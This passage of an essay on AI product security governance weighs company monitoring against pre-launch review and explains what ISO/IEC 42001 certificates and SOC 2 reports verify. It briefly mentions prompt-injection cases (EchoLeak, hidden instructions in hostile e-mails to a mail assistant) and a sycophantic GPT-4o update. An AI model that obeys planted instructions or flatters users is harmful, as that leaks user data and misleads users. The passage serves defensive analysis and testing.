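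As far as public accounts show, the companies' own monitoring discovered none of the four failures described here. Researchers found the first two, a developer found the third by chance, and journalists exposed the fourth. This doesn't prove that monitoring is useless, because problems that a company detects and fixes quickly rarely make the news. OpenAI, for example, noticed the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. But OpenAI could restore the old model, and a company can't undo the theft of a contract. Monitoring is therefore a good second defence against frequent, mild failures, but a poor substitute for review when a single failure does lasting damage.

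### What the delay costs

Companies say even less about the time and resources that reviews take than about their benefits. Lipner and Howard write that the security pushes significantly affected product teams' plans, resources and schedules, and would have been much harder without support from top management. AWS says that its Guardians shorten reviews but does not say how long a review takes.

The best outside data cover software approval in general. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, found that approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, harmed delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside approval led to fewer failed changes.

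This is a fair warning about committees that approve work they do not understand. But a failed change in this research usually means one that causes an outage or needs an urgent repair, so the research does not show that security reviews fail. EchoLeak caused no outage, and a product that leaks data silently can have an excellent record by this measure.

Delay can also make customers less safe. In 2007 Mozilla criticised Microsoft for holding some finished security fixes until the next service pack, which could take a year or more. Microsoft waited because service packs got more thorough testing, but attackers could find the flaws in the meantime. A company should therefore have a faster route for security fixes than for new features.

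The harm from delaying a launch depends on what users go without while they wait. Microsoft used a ten-month delay to add encryption and a safer default setting to Recall, which was reasonable because few people urgently needed the feature. A similar delay would be much harder to justify for a tool that detects fraud or helps blind people read their mail.

### What outside auditors verify

Customers who cannot inspect a company's reviews often ask for a certificate instead. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set policies, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibility, keep records and correct problems. An independent certification body examines the documents, interviews staff and samples the records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

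The certificate applies to the management system, and only within a stated scope. AWS, for instance, announced a certification in November 2024 that covered four of its services. That certification does not mean that the auditor attacked those services or found them safe. An auditor of the mail assistant's maker might confirm that the assistant has a threat model, that a named manager signed it and that the team closed every finding on time, even if the threat model omits hidden instructions.

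Sampling limits what the auditor can conclude even about the paperwork. If 5 percent of launches skipped review and the auditor checks 25 at random, there is about a 28 percent chance that the sample will include none of them. Silent launches are even harder to detect, because they may not be on the list from which the auditor draws the sample.

SOC 2 reports are written by accountants about a company's security and related controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed at one point in time, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Customers are better off asking for a Type 2 report. A company's self-attestation is weaker than either type because no outsider checks it. Zahan and colleagues note that a White House memorandum asked for self-attestation of secure development practices, and their own results show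 that little was known about which practices reduce flaws.

Microsoft has joined the Appia Foundation, a new body that plans to write common specifications for checking AI products and their components. If those specifications required an auditor to send hostile e-mails to the mail assistant, report how many succeeded, and repeat the test for each new model, customers would learn far more than they would from a certificate for the process.
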